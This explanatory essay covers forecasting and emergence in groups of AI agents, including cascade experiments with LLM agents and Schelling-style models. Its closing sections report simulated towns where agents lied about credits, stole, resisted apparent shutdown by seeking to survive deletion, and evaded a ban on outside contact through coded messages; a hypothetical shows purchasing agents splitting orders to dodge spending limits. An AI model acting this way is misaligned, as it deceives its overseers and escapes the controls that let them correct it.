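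Another objection is that many of these models seem to need the kind of outside adjustment that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. According to *Paths to self-organized criticality*, they require either something that supervises the whole system or a process whose rate someone has tuned to zero. In the sandpile, for example, new grains must arrive so slowly that every avalanche finishes before the next grain lands.

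By 1991, when the magazine article *Self-Organized Criticality* appeared, the proposed applications included earthquakes, markets and ecosystems. In *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015) separate the core claim, that some systems tune themselves to a critical point, from the much broader claim that all power laws arise this way. They consider the core claim sound, but write that its only unquestioned support comes from computer models. They reject the broader claim as long known to be wrong. A power law in failures among AI agents would therefore not show that the agents had tuned themselves to a critical point. The simple threshold model can also produce a power law, and it has no mechanism that adjusts the network.

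### A thousand agents and four posts

The threshold model assumes that agents respond to the fraction of their neighbours that are on. To check this, researchers would have to put the same agent in the same situation many times, which they can seldom do with people but can do with a language model. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how a single agent responds to its neighbours and used the results to forecast cascades among 1,000 agents.

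Each agent was a copy of mistral:7b, a small model that anyone can download, running at a temperature of 0.3. It was prompted to act as a social media user who tries to maximize engagement. The agent was shown a post, was told that m of the k peers it follows supported the post, and had to answer yes or no on whether to reshare it. The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun".

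At the start, some randomly chosen agents shared the post. In each round, the program asked each remaining agent whether to share it if more of that agent's contacts had shared since its last decision. Agents could not undo a share. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

Baumann and Starnini used three types of network. Two had random links, with an average of 2 or 5 contacts per agent. In the third, each new agent linked to three existing ones in a way that produced hubs. The average there was about 6 contacts, but most agents had 3 to 5 while the largest hub had 155. For each post and network, they ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed fractions, which are the shares of agents that start with the post. (One combination had only nine.)

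They define the *tipping seed* as the seed fraction at which the cascade reaches half of all agents. Their calculations from the measured responses gave these values:

| Post | Random links, average 2 | Random links, average 5 | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | Not reached by 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
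| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The language-model populations tipped at similar points. Depending on the post, they needed a seed fraction between 5.9% and 20.6% on the denser random networks and between 5.6% and 14.7% on the networks with hubs. For the gun post on the sparse network, they reached half at a seed fraction of about 3%. These runs used seed fractions of 2% or more, so they could not directly test the calculated value of 1.6%.

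Only some of these values mark a sudden change. On the sparse network, cascades of the first three posts grew smoothly with the seed, so passing one half had no special importance. The final size of these cascades jumped on the other two networks, and that of the gun post jumped on all three. On the sparse network, for example, the gun post's calculated cascade jumped to 73% of agents at a seed of 1.6%, or 16 agents.

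### How one agent responds

To explain these differences, Baumann and Starnini measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent with k contacts shares a post when asked once, given that m of those contacts have shared it. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, covering nearly every k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

When 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, an agent shared with a probability of at most 1%. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The fraction is the same in both cases, so a rule based on the fraction alone can't describe these agents. A rule based on the number alone doesn't work either, as the points where sharing becomes more likely than not show:

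| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12 to 18 |

An agent with more contacts needs a larger number of them, but a smaller fraction, to reach its threshold. People may behave differently. Baumann and Starnini cite research in which Skype users' thresholds did not appear to depend on how many contacts they had, and other work in which well-connected Twitter users were less likely to share any given message.

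The low threshold fraction of hubs may help to explain why networks with hubs tipped most easily for three of the four posts. In the threshold model, uneven numbers of neighbours made a network more resistant to random shocks, but hubs in that model had the same threshold fraction as other agents. The comparison is loose, because the threshold model's result concerned shocks to a single agent, while the cascades with posts began with many agents.

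The posts differed most when an agent had few contacts. If one of its three contacts had shared, the agent shared the gun post with a probability of 82%, compared with 23% for defunding the police, 20% for limiting migration and 2% for stopping it. On the sparse network, this gives R = 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. If each sharer brings in 0.79 more on average, a chain reaches nearly five agents in total (1 + 0.79 + 0.79² + … = 4.8). A few such chains can meet, and agents where they meet see two sharers instead of one. This is probably why such a small seed was enough even though R was below 1.

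An agent may get several chances to share, so f alone does not give the probability that it has shared by the end. If m of its contacts eventually share, it has faced the question at one sharer, at two, and so on up to m, unless it agreed earlier. The probability that it has shared is 1 minus the probability that it declined every time:

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) (1 − f(2, k)) … (1 − f(m, k))

Suppose an agent shares with a probability of 10% when one contact has shared, 30% when two have and 60% when three have. The probability that it declines all three times is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252, so the probability that it shares is about 75%. Using the 60% alone would underestimate the cascade. For some agents with many contacts, the probability of sharing at a given step (f) fell slightly as the number of contacts who had shared (m) increased. The cumulative probability (F) can never fall, because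 another chance to share can't undo an earlier decision to share.

### From one agent to the network

Once f is known, random draws can replace the queries to the language model, as in the large naming-game simulations. A mean-field calculation is faster still. Let s be the seed fraction and q the probability that a random link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

q = s + (1 − s) Σₖ (kpₖ/z) A(k, q)

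Here A(k, q) is the average of F(m, k) when each of the agent's other k − 1 contacts has shared with probability q. The calculation starts at q = 0 and repeatedly puts the result back into the right-hand side until q stops changing. The final value of q gives the size of the cascade.

A simple case shows where the tipping point comes from. Suppose every agent has four contacts and shares as soon as two of them have shared. An agent at the end of a link has three other contacts, and the probability that at least two of them have shared is 3q² − 2q³. The equation becomes

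q = s + (1 − s)(3q² − 2q³)

With a seed of 10%, q rises to 0.167 and stops. The final sizes are:

| Seed | Final size of the cascade |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 11% | 30% |
| 12% | 100% |

When the seed is below one ninth (11.1%), the equation has a solution at a low value of q, and the cascade stops there. Above one ninth, that solution disappears and q rises until everyone has shared, even though each agent follows the same rule at a seed of 12% as at 11%.

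With the measured responses, both methods closely matched the cascades of the full language-model populations. This is unsurprising because the agents had no memory and each decision depended only on the post, m and k, so a random draw with the right probability is equivalent to querying the model. The agreement confirms that the method works when the measurement includes everything the agents respond to, but it doesn't show that real agents respond only to these three inputs.

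The one small discrepancy was that the post about the police, and to a lesser extent the one about limiting migration, spread slightly earlier than the measured responses predicted. The same model answered the same prompt in both settings, so this should not have happened, and Baumann and Starnini do not explain it.

### What an average leaves out

Using one response curve for all agents takes fewer measurements than measuring f for every number of contacts. Earlier forecasts used a single curve, including Flint and colleagues' forecast for the naming game, where this was reasonable because all agents faced the same situation. To see how a single curve performs on a network, Baumann and Starnini treated each of their measured curves as a function of the fraction m/k and averaged them over all the numbers of contacts that occurred.

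The averaged curve failed worst on the networks with hubs, where its predictions of cascade size were off by an average of 17% to 38% of all agents, depending on the post. Only 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, but their curves made up 94% of the average, because the average gave each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had it. The averaged curve therefore described a hub, which shares when a small fraction of its contacts has shared. When applied to all agents, it predicted a global cascade from a seed of 1% or less, but the true tipping seeds were between 4% and 13%.

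Part of this error comes from the way they averaged. When they weighted each curve by how often a link leads to an agent with that number of contacts, the error on the networks with hubs fell to between 0.04 and 0.15. But the weighted average did worse than the plain one in three of the twelve combinations of post and network, and no average removed the error. The direction of the error could also change. For the gun post on the sparse network, the plain average gave a 45% chance of sharing when a third of an agent's contacts had shared, but the measured value for one contact out of three was 82%, so the plain average failed to predict a global cascade that happened.

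Applying measurements from one large group to everyone was usually even worse. Baumann and Starnini tried this with the curve for 155 contacts. When they matched agents by the fraction of contacts that had shared the post, every network tipped from the smallest seed. When they matched agents by the number of contacts that had shared it, the post hardly spread. An operator who tests an agent in one big shared channel could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how the same agent would behave in a network of small teams.

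A correction factor would not solve the problem. On the denser random networks, the number of contacts affected responses to three of the posts to almost the same degree, yet the errors were 0.04, 0.07 and 0.11. The error depends on whether the averaged curve is wrong at the values of m and k that agents meet during the cascade, and this differs from post to post. Averaging is harmless only when all agents have the same number of contacts.

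Errors in the response also grow as they pass through the network, and they grow most near the tipping point. Suppose an error adds one link that leads to a sharer. Because that sharer influences others, the extra link produces on average g more links, then g² and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − g) including the first. In the example with four contacts, g is 0.32 at a seed of 5%, 0.75 at 10% and 0.93 at 11%. The total is therefore 1.5, 4 and 14, and it grows without limit as the seed approaches one ninth. A measurement accurate enough to forecast a cascade well below the tipping point may be too rough to show whether a cascade near that point will spread.

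Near the tipping point, even a perfect measurement of the seed fraction gives only a probability that a cascade will spread in a single run, because runs with the same seed fraction can end differently. The average over many runs therefore rises more gradually than in the mean-field calculation, which leaves out chance and produces a sharp jump.

### Beyond yes-or-no agents

The experiment covered one small language model, one prompt and four short posts. Baumann and Starnini did not test whether the unusual response to the gun post would persist with different wording. Ye and colleagues found large effects from prompt format, which is a reason to check. The prompt also instructed agents to seek engagement and described contacts who had shared the post as its supporters, which may have made agents more willing to follow others.

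Memory would be a more fundamental change, because the formula for F multiplies the probabilities of declining, which is correct only if each decision is independent of earlier ones. An agent that remembers declining a post twice might decline again to be consistent, or might give in because the post keeps reappearing. Deployed agents also read what their contacts wrote, know who wrote it and can do more than answer yes or no. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such factors to the measurement one at a time until the predicted cascades match the simulated ones. But each addition multiplies the number of situations to measure, which already grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

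The method also requires a forecaster to know how many contacts agents have, and it assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely linked to one another. Real networks often contain tightly connected groups, and their links change over time. An operator who assigns agents to fixed teams can look up the links. But if agents influence one another through shared files and calendars, the operator may first have to find out which agents observe which others.

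## Emergence and the limits of computing an outcome in advance

The cascade forecasts replaced a thousand language-model agents with a calculation based on measured responses. Some group outcomes may not allow such a shortcut, so a forecaster would have to run the group to find out what happens. People often call these outcomes emergent, but they use the word in several senses.

### Surprise, weak emergence and strong emergence

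Defining an emergent property as one that a group has and none of its members has is common but too broad. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, objects that even a deck of cards has such properties. Any group of ten agents also has one, since the group has ten members and no single agent does.

People often call a phenomenon emergent only because it surprises them. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. He also describes emergence as a psychological property, because it depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to work out. One of his examples is an operating system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users. Its engineers might be surprised by that number at first and predict it correctly a week later, although the system had not changed.

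Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) gave the term a stricter meaning that does not depend on the observer. A property of a whole system is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the rules for the parts and the system's external conditions, but a forecaster can derive it only by simulation. The external conditions include the starting state, any later input from outside, and the result of every random draw. Simulation means applying the rules step by step, so the work grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast reaches. The intellect Laplace imagined would calculate faster than a person, but it would still have to take every step.

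Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Some patterns have obvious futures, such as a two-by-two block of living cells, which never changes because each cell has three living neighbours. The R pentomino has only five living cells, but it grows so irregularly that nobody can tell by inspection whether it will grow forever. People found by running it that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

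It is hard to show that a particular outcome can be derived "only by simulation". Bedau writes that, as far as anyone knows, all we can do with the R pentomino is run it, which leaves open the possibility of a shorter derivation. The definition may also be too broad, since a patternless result could be just as hard to derive. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, therefore also requires the property to be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of the parts can capture it.

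A phenomenon is *strongly emergent* if the truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from the truths about its parts. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is the one clear case, while Bedau finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little use for it in science. The dispute hardly affects forecasts of AI agents, because the behaviour of a group of programs follows from the software, the model weights, the inputs and the random draws, and so can be at most weakly emergent.

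### Schelling's divided neighbourhood

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) studied how the individual choices of two kinds of people can divide a neighbourhood. *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* (2024) describes a version in which a household on a checkerboard is content if at least half of its eight neighbours are of its own kind.

A four-by-four grid is enough to show what happens. Seven X households and seven O households start in a chessboard pattern, with two squares empty. A household's neighbours are the households on adjacent squares, including diagonals. The program goes through the squares in reading order and moves any household with fewer than half its neighbours of its own type to the nearest empty square where at least half would be.

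| Row | Start | After one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X O X O | O O X X |
| 2 | O – – X | O O X X |
| 3 | X O X O | – O X X |
| 4 | O X O X | O O – X |

The X in the top left corner has two neighbours, both O, so it moves to the empty square diagonally below it, where three of its six neighbours are X. This leaves the O beside the corner with one O among its three neighbours, so it moves into the corner. After eight moves, every household is content, and the share of neighbouring pairs that are of the same kind has risen from 37% to 75%.

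No household required more than half of its neighbors to be of its own kind. The same 14 households could have been content in four separate clusters, two of each kind, with the middle squares still empty. A researcher who tested one household would find a mild preference and no sign of the division. Pancs and Vriend (2003) report that segregation results even if every agent strictly prefers perfect integration.

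The Schelling model shows how segregation can arise, but it does not show how it actually arose. *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* says that such simulations can reproduce patterns found in real cities. A web page titled *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model beautiful but says it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. Both may be right, because different causes can produce the same pattern.

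### Two copies of GPT-2

Language models can also behave differently when they interact than when they run alone. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, connected two identical copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Both copies started from the same topic, the shape of the Earth, and wrote at most 35 tokens at a time for 200 rounds. Each prompt included messages the copy had written earlier. If the copy was set to receive messages from the other copy, the prompt also included up to three recent ones.

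A classifier labelled each round as a failed generation, a category called D, or other output. At a temperature of 0.01, about 4% of rounds were D when the copies ran separately. When one copy sent messages and ignored the replies, its share of D rounds stayed at about 4%, but the listener's rose to about 25%. When the copies swapped roles, the other copy's share changed instead. When both listened, they both had high shares of D. Li and colleagues repeated each set-up ten times, and the gap between sender and listener was many times larger than its standard error.

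The effect did not require a live partner. When the researchers replaced the sender with recorded messages from a third copy, the gap was 22 percentage points, compared with 21 for live messages. Giving the listener more of its own earlier text produced a gap of only 3 points. Neither copy behaved this way in isolation, but the behaviour was one copy's response to a certain kind of input, so a researcher could have found it by testing a single copy with recorded messages.

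Part of the rise in D may come from a rise in output of any kind. At this temperature, the sender's share of failed rounds was 60 percentage points higher than the listener's. Li and colleagues describe the changes with a model in which output moves between failure and other text, and between other text and D. Let λ be the chance per round of leaving failure and c the chance of returning to it, and let μ be the chance of entering D and d the chance of leaving it. In the long run,

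failed : other : D = c/λ : 1 : μ/d

Suppose c/λ = 2 and μ/d = 1/8, which gives 64% failures and 4% D. If incoming messages reduce c/λ to 1/16 and change nothing else, D rises to about 11%. For D to reach 26%, μ/d must also rise to 3/8. With these invented numbers, fewer failures would account for about a third of the increase from 4% to 26%. Li and colleagues report that the gap persists when they exclude failed rounds, so failures are probably not the whole explanation.

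The order of the messages also mattered in one example. The researchers sent a copy five fixed questions, four about hurting people or oneself and one about whether vaccines are bad. In the original order, with the vaccine question last, the copy agreed with most of the harmful suggestions. In reverse order, it first defended vaccines and then answered each question about harm with one "Yes" and a string of "No". Each reply became part of the context for the next question. This was a single pair of runs, so it doesn't show how often order matters.

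These results are weak evidence about the agents that companies now deploy. GPT-2 has no training in following instructions or refusing harmful requests, and at such a low temperature its output easily gets stuck. The label D is also hard to interpret. The article defines it only in a supplement and uses it only to compare conditions, so a higher share of D shows that the kind of output changed, not that it became more harmful. The share of strictly correct answers barely differed between sender and listener. The experiment supports the conclusion that testing a model alone can miss how it responds to another model's messages, which is narrower than the article's phrase "alien behavioral state" suggests.

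### The argument from computation

Anyone with a computer can run Schelling's model or a pair of GPT-2 copies and look at the result. A more general argument says that no method can foretell every outcome of some multi-agent systems, however much computing power the forecaster has. It goes as follows:

1. Some systems with very simple rules can carry out any computation.
2. No general procedure can answer every question about the future of such a system.
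3. Groups of learning agents can behave like such a system.
4. So no general procedure can foretell every outcome of such groups.

The Game of Life is one of those simple systems. A glider, a pattern of five living cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so gliders can carry signals. Other patterns emit gliders or destroy them. Conway proved that these parts can form logic gates and a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program.

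Rule 110 is simpler still. It acts on a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are 1. This rule can also carry out any computation.

The limit on forecasting such systems comes from the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always answer this question. Then a program P could read another program's text and use H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. P runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When P receives its own text, it stops exactly if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist. Bedau points out that because a Life pattern can run any program, no procedure can determine for every pattern whether it will ever settle.

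The link to learning agents is more recent. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that, with suitable payoffs, the replicator equation can approximate practically any smooth dynamical system arbitrarily closely. The paper uses the equation to reproduce the motion of Lorenz's fluid model.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) used an exact construction in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, because the errors in an approximation can build up over a computation that may run forever. They started from a system of equations in 18 variables that other mathematicians had proved could run any program. They extended the equations so that trajectories starting elsewhere approach the region where the computation happens, then shifted them so that every variable stays positive. They then converted the equations into the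 replicator equation for two identical learners in a specially built game. The program and its input set the learners' starting strategies, and the program stops with a certain output if and only if the strategies enter a certain region. Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every starting point, whether learning in this game will reach a given region.

Andrade and colleagues also conclude that no procedure can decide in general whether learning approaches an equilibrium. They reason that this is a special case of deciding whether learning reaches a given region. This conclusion is less secure, because a special case of an undecidable problem can be easy to decide, and the regions in their proof represent the outputs of programs, not equilibria.

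Agents built from language models don't need such a construction if they can run code. Suppose an agent has instructions to message a colleague when a program finishes. To predict whether the message will ever arrive, a forecaster has to know whether the program ever finishes. Only one agent acts in this example, so undecidability is not specific to groups.

### Undecidable and irreducible

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a different limit, *computational irreducibility*. A system is irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps faster than computing every step. Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1, is reducible. A run of 1,000 ones loses one cell at each end per step, so its length after 300 steps can be calculated as 1,000 − 600 = 400 without computing the steps in between.

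A question is *undecidable* if no procedure gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. The question "Will this Life pattern ever settle?" is undecidable, but "Will it have settled by step 2,000?" isn't, because running 2,000 steps always answers it. Irreducibility means that no method can answer the second question with less computation than running the pattern. Both limits apply even to a forecaster who knows the rules and the starting state exactly, whereas the limit from chaos comes from not knowing the starting state exactly.

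An irreducible system may still be predictable in practice if a simulation of it runs faster than the system itself. A simulated group of agents can skip the hours that real agents spend waiting for people to reply, but it still has to make the calls to the language model, so it won't be much faster if those calls take up most of the time.

### Hard cases and finite machines

Particular cases can still be answerable when no general procedure exists. An empty Life grid stays empty, and the two-by-two block never changes. Andrade and colleagues say that undecidability may not hold for specific games or ways of learning. Their proof doesn't show that ordinary games contain computers. It allows the special game to have up to about 10¹⁷ moves, although they expect a much smaller game would do.

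The result also depends on learning being continuous and exact, but real learning programs adjust their strategies in separate steps. Andrade and colleagues could prove only that multiplicative weights, the stepwise version of the replicator equation, can run any program for a limited number of steps. Whether it can do so without a limit remains open. The result is also vulnerable to noise. The game has a fixed number of moves, but its starting strategies must represent infinitely many inputs, so some of them must be extremely close together, and a rounding error of any fixed size would make some inputs indistinguishable.

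Real computers have finite memory, so undecidability in the strict sense does not apply to them. Without outside input or randomness, a finite machine must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. Watching for the first repeated state therefore reveals whether the machine will ever stop. But this may be infeasible in practice, because even 300 bits of memory, enough for fewer than 40 characters of plain text, have about 10⁹⁰ possible states. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

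Deployed agents usually work under deadlines and spending limits, so practical questions about them also concern a limited period. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation needed to answer these questions. Irreducibility would explain why that amount can't be reduced, but hardly anyone has proved it for a system of practical interest. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of only one proven case among the 256 elementary cellular automata, Rule 110.

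### Questions that stay answerable

Forecasters seldom need every detail. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing roughly 10²⁵ air molecules. Their individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's temperature is still easy to forecast. Describing a system by fewer, broader quantities is called *coarse-graining*.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse descriptions of all 256 rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and searched for a new rule that predicts the block values without tracking the individual cells. Running the original rule and then grouping the cells must give exactly the same result as grouping them first and then running the new rule.

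Rule 146 shows how this can work. A cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The patterns look random, but three 1s in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, and so from nine in a row three steps earlier. Suppose the row is divided into blocks of three cells, and a block is full if all its cells are 1. After three steps, a block is full exactly if it and both neighbouring blocks were full before. This is Rule 128 applied to blocks, so the shortcut for that rule works here too. A run of 30 full blocks has no full blocks left after 45 steps, regardless of the surrounding cells.

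Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 rules, but some of these are as complicated as the originals, so they don't make all 240 rules predictable. No one has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110's irreducibility is established, but its simplest coarse version predicts only that the sequence 01010 never appears after the start. This is an invariant, though Israeli and Goldenfeld call the resulting dynamics trivial. Their work shows that irreducibility doesn't rule out coarse forecasts, but not that a useful one usually exists or how to find it.

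Some coarse questions are as hard to answer as detailed ones. Whether a pattern in Conway's Game of Life will ever settle is a yes-or-no question about the whole grid, but it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every pattern. Coarse-graining helps only if the discarded details don't affect the quantity being forecast.

*An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (2012) studies Schelling's model with households along a line, each wanting at least half of a neighbourhood of size w to share its colour. It proves that the process almost certainly freezes, with most households in single-colour runs whose length is at least proportional to w and at most proportional to w². The proof doesn't determine where the runs will be, because that depends on the starting arrangement and the order of the moves.

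Mathematicians have even derived results that few people would guess. *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015) cites a proof that lowering the required share from 50% to 49% makes the length of the runs grow exponentially with w. This is probably because fewer households are discontented at the start, so the first clusters have more room to grow before they meet. *Self-organized Segregation on the Grid* (2017) proves that large single-colour regions are also the expected result on a two-dimensional grid when households require between about 43% and 57%, though the proof excludes exactly half. If one kind of household is a minority of at most 25%, *Minority population in the one-dimensional Schelling model of segregation* (2015) finds either complete segregation or almost none, depending on whether households require more than half.

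These outcomes are surprising but not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because people derived them without simulation. The exact final map may well be weakly emergent. One system can therefore have both kinds of property, and a forecaster can't tell from the label "emergent" which questions are worth asking.

When no proof is available, repeated runs can still show how often an outcome occurs. Bedau suggests starting the Game of Life from many random grids and counting how many produce a glider within 100 steps.

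### Unpredictability as a goal

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, call the unpredictability of simulated societies "a feature to be embraced". They object that most simulations with language-model agents use fixed tasks, closed environments and narrow measures of success. In their view, such simulations rarely show institutions breaking down, coalitions forming or values changing, and then only within rules the designers set. They want agents and environments that keep changing each other, and they treat failures such as invented facts or lost memories as clues to what a design leaves out.

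This is a reasonable aim for research on societies, since a simulation limited to a fixed list of outcomes can't reveal one that its designers overlooked. But a surprising result is weak evidence that a simulation is realistic. The GPT-5.2 agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma stopped cooperating when a bulleted list replaced a paragraph, a surprising result that is probably weak evidence about human societies.

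The position also concerns simulations, where a collapse wastes only computing time. A company whose purchasing agents share a real budget has no reason to welcome an unforeseen rush, although it might want to see one in a simulation first. Chen and colleagues themselves list evaluating unexpected behaviour among the field's unsolved problems.

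## Why rules fixed in advance miss collective outcomes

A company that cannot predict how its purchasing agents will behave can still try to forbid the outcomes it fears. It usually does this with *static rules*, such as "no order above $3,000 without approval", which are set before deployment and stay the same whatever the system does. These rules miss collective outcomes for three reasons.

A rule about single acts may miss harm that agents cause together. Suppose a company limits the size of each order, and ten agents each place one permitted order of $2,900 a day. Together they spend $29,000 a day and use up the monthly budget of $100,000 on the fourth day. Schelling's households similarly divided their neighbourhood, although each made only a modest demand. Lowering the limit on single orders would slow the spending without capping it, so the company needs a rule that limits total spending.

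Agents may also reinterpret or break a rule when circumstances change. Suppose the company allows exceptions in an emergency. In the first week, an agent that runs low on printer paper waits for approval. In the last week, with little money left, it calls the same shortage an emergency, or splits a $6,000 order into three of $2,000. If it writes in the shared notes that this worked, the other agents may do the same.

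The third reason is that the rule's author did not foresee the situation. Suppose all ten agents must buy from the cheapest approved supplier. If a fault sets every price in one supplier's catalogue to zero, all ten follow the rule exactly and send that supplier their orders for the month. The company can add an exception for prices of zero only after somebody thinks of that case.

### Five towns with the same prohibitions

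*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) observed agents under fixed prohibitions for 15 days. The researchers, from the New York startup Emergence AI, built five simulated towns with ten agents in each. Every town had the same roles, such as explorer or conflict mediator, and the same set of more than 120 tools. Agents lost energy constantly, had to spend credits to recharge, and died if their energy ran out. They could steal credits or earn them by presenting their achievements for the others to vote on. Four towns each ran on a different language model, and the fifth mixed all four.

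The prompt called violence criminal and theft illegal. The descriptions of the tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings repeated that these acts were crimes, but the software let agents use the tools. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own summary of the study.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
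| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals for new rules and other measures, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All agents dead after about four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All agents dead within seven days, without ever voting |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

For the mixed town, the paper's own count for each agent adds up to only 237, and neither document explains the difference.

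The prohibitions also conflicted with other instructions. The prompt listed punching as a way to regain influence, one of the needs agents had to maintain, just before it called violence criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", and the conflict mediator's role included physical confrontations. An agent that threw a punch therefore broke one instruction while following another. In the Grok town this happened within hours, and five agents had broken rules by the end of the first day. That looks more like a model resolving conflicting instructions than gradually abandoning a clear rule.

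The Claude town shows how a group can follow the rules against crime and still behave badly. An audit of the credit records confirmed 18 cases of an agent falsely telling others it had no credits left, more than in any other town. This count is inflated because a claim sent to five agents counted five times. The automatic deception classifier flagged nothing in this town for the first nine days, so a one-week test would have missed the deception. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts in one place but say in another that it broke no explicit rule.

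### One reported run per town

All five towns started alike, but crediting the models with every difference between them requires knowing how much two runs of the same town differ. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each town "several times" and that its general course was consistent, but they don't give the number of runs. Their figures come from one representative run per town, with no measure of spread, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap between 683 crimes and 183 is due to the models and how much to chance.

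The consistency across runs would be valuable evidence if Akkil and colleagues documented it. If survival were a coin toss unrelated to the model, three runs of one town would all end alike a quarter of the time, and this would happen in all five towns only about once in a thousand. The consistency would also be evidence against sensitive dependence, because if several runs of one design ended alike, the broad outcome did not depend on small differences at the start. Akkil and colleagues write that small differences on the first day grew into very different behaviour by the second week, but the towns also differed in design, because they ran on different models.

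The mixed town raises the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Emergence AI, Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves began intimidating others and stealing there. The paper's logs contain a single episode. A Gemini agent called Flora had twice burned down the home of a Claude agent called Kade. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and the town's other Claude agent committed none.

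The timing and target of the episode make a reaction to Flora much more likely than chance, although chance alone could explain the contrast with the Claude town. The two agents had one such episode in 8,168 actions. If each agent in the Claude town was about as active as Kade was there, the town took some 18,000 actions, and at the same rate it would have had no such episode about 11% of the time. Akkil and colleagues call the reaction *normative drift*, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Retaliation seems a better description, because the violations had one target and did not recur. The Claude town had no arsonist, so its agents never faced the same provocation.

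Agents may also behave better when they live alongside other models. Grok agents broke a rule in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. That difference might not hold up, because the mixed town had only three Grok agents, who filled three of the ten roles.

### A second experiment with planned shocks

In September 2026 Emergence AI published Emergence World 2, which added surprises that were not in the agents' rules. Qubit's Hungarian report *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight identical towns of ten agents each, started on 29 June. Seven towns ran on one model each (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5), and the eighth used a mix of models.

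The researchers left the agents alone at first and then staged three shocks:

- On day 4, messages promised free credits to agents that followed a link and ran some code. A later wave put the code in the message itself.
- On day 10, a forged circular from the town hall announced that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI projects, including the town.
- On day 13, a search tool appeared that could read other agents' private diaries. A notice stated openly that it came from a hack.

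Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to remove one of the group. When they believed humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

In another case, agents seem to have worked around a rule. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that the researchers had forbidden contact with the world outside the simulation. Agents in the Claude town concluded that such contact was the fastest way to grow their economy. According to Satya Nitta, who co-founded the company, they stopped using the word "contact" and kept pursuing outside contact in coded messages.

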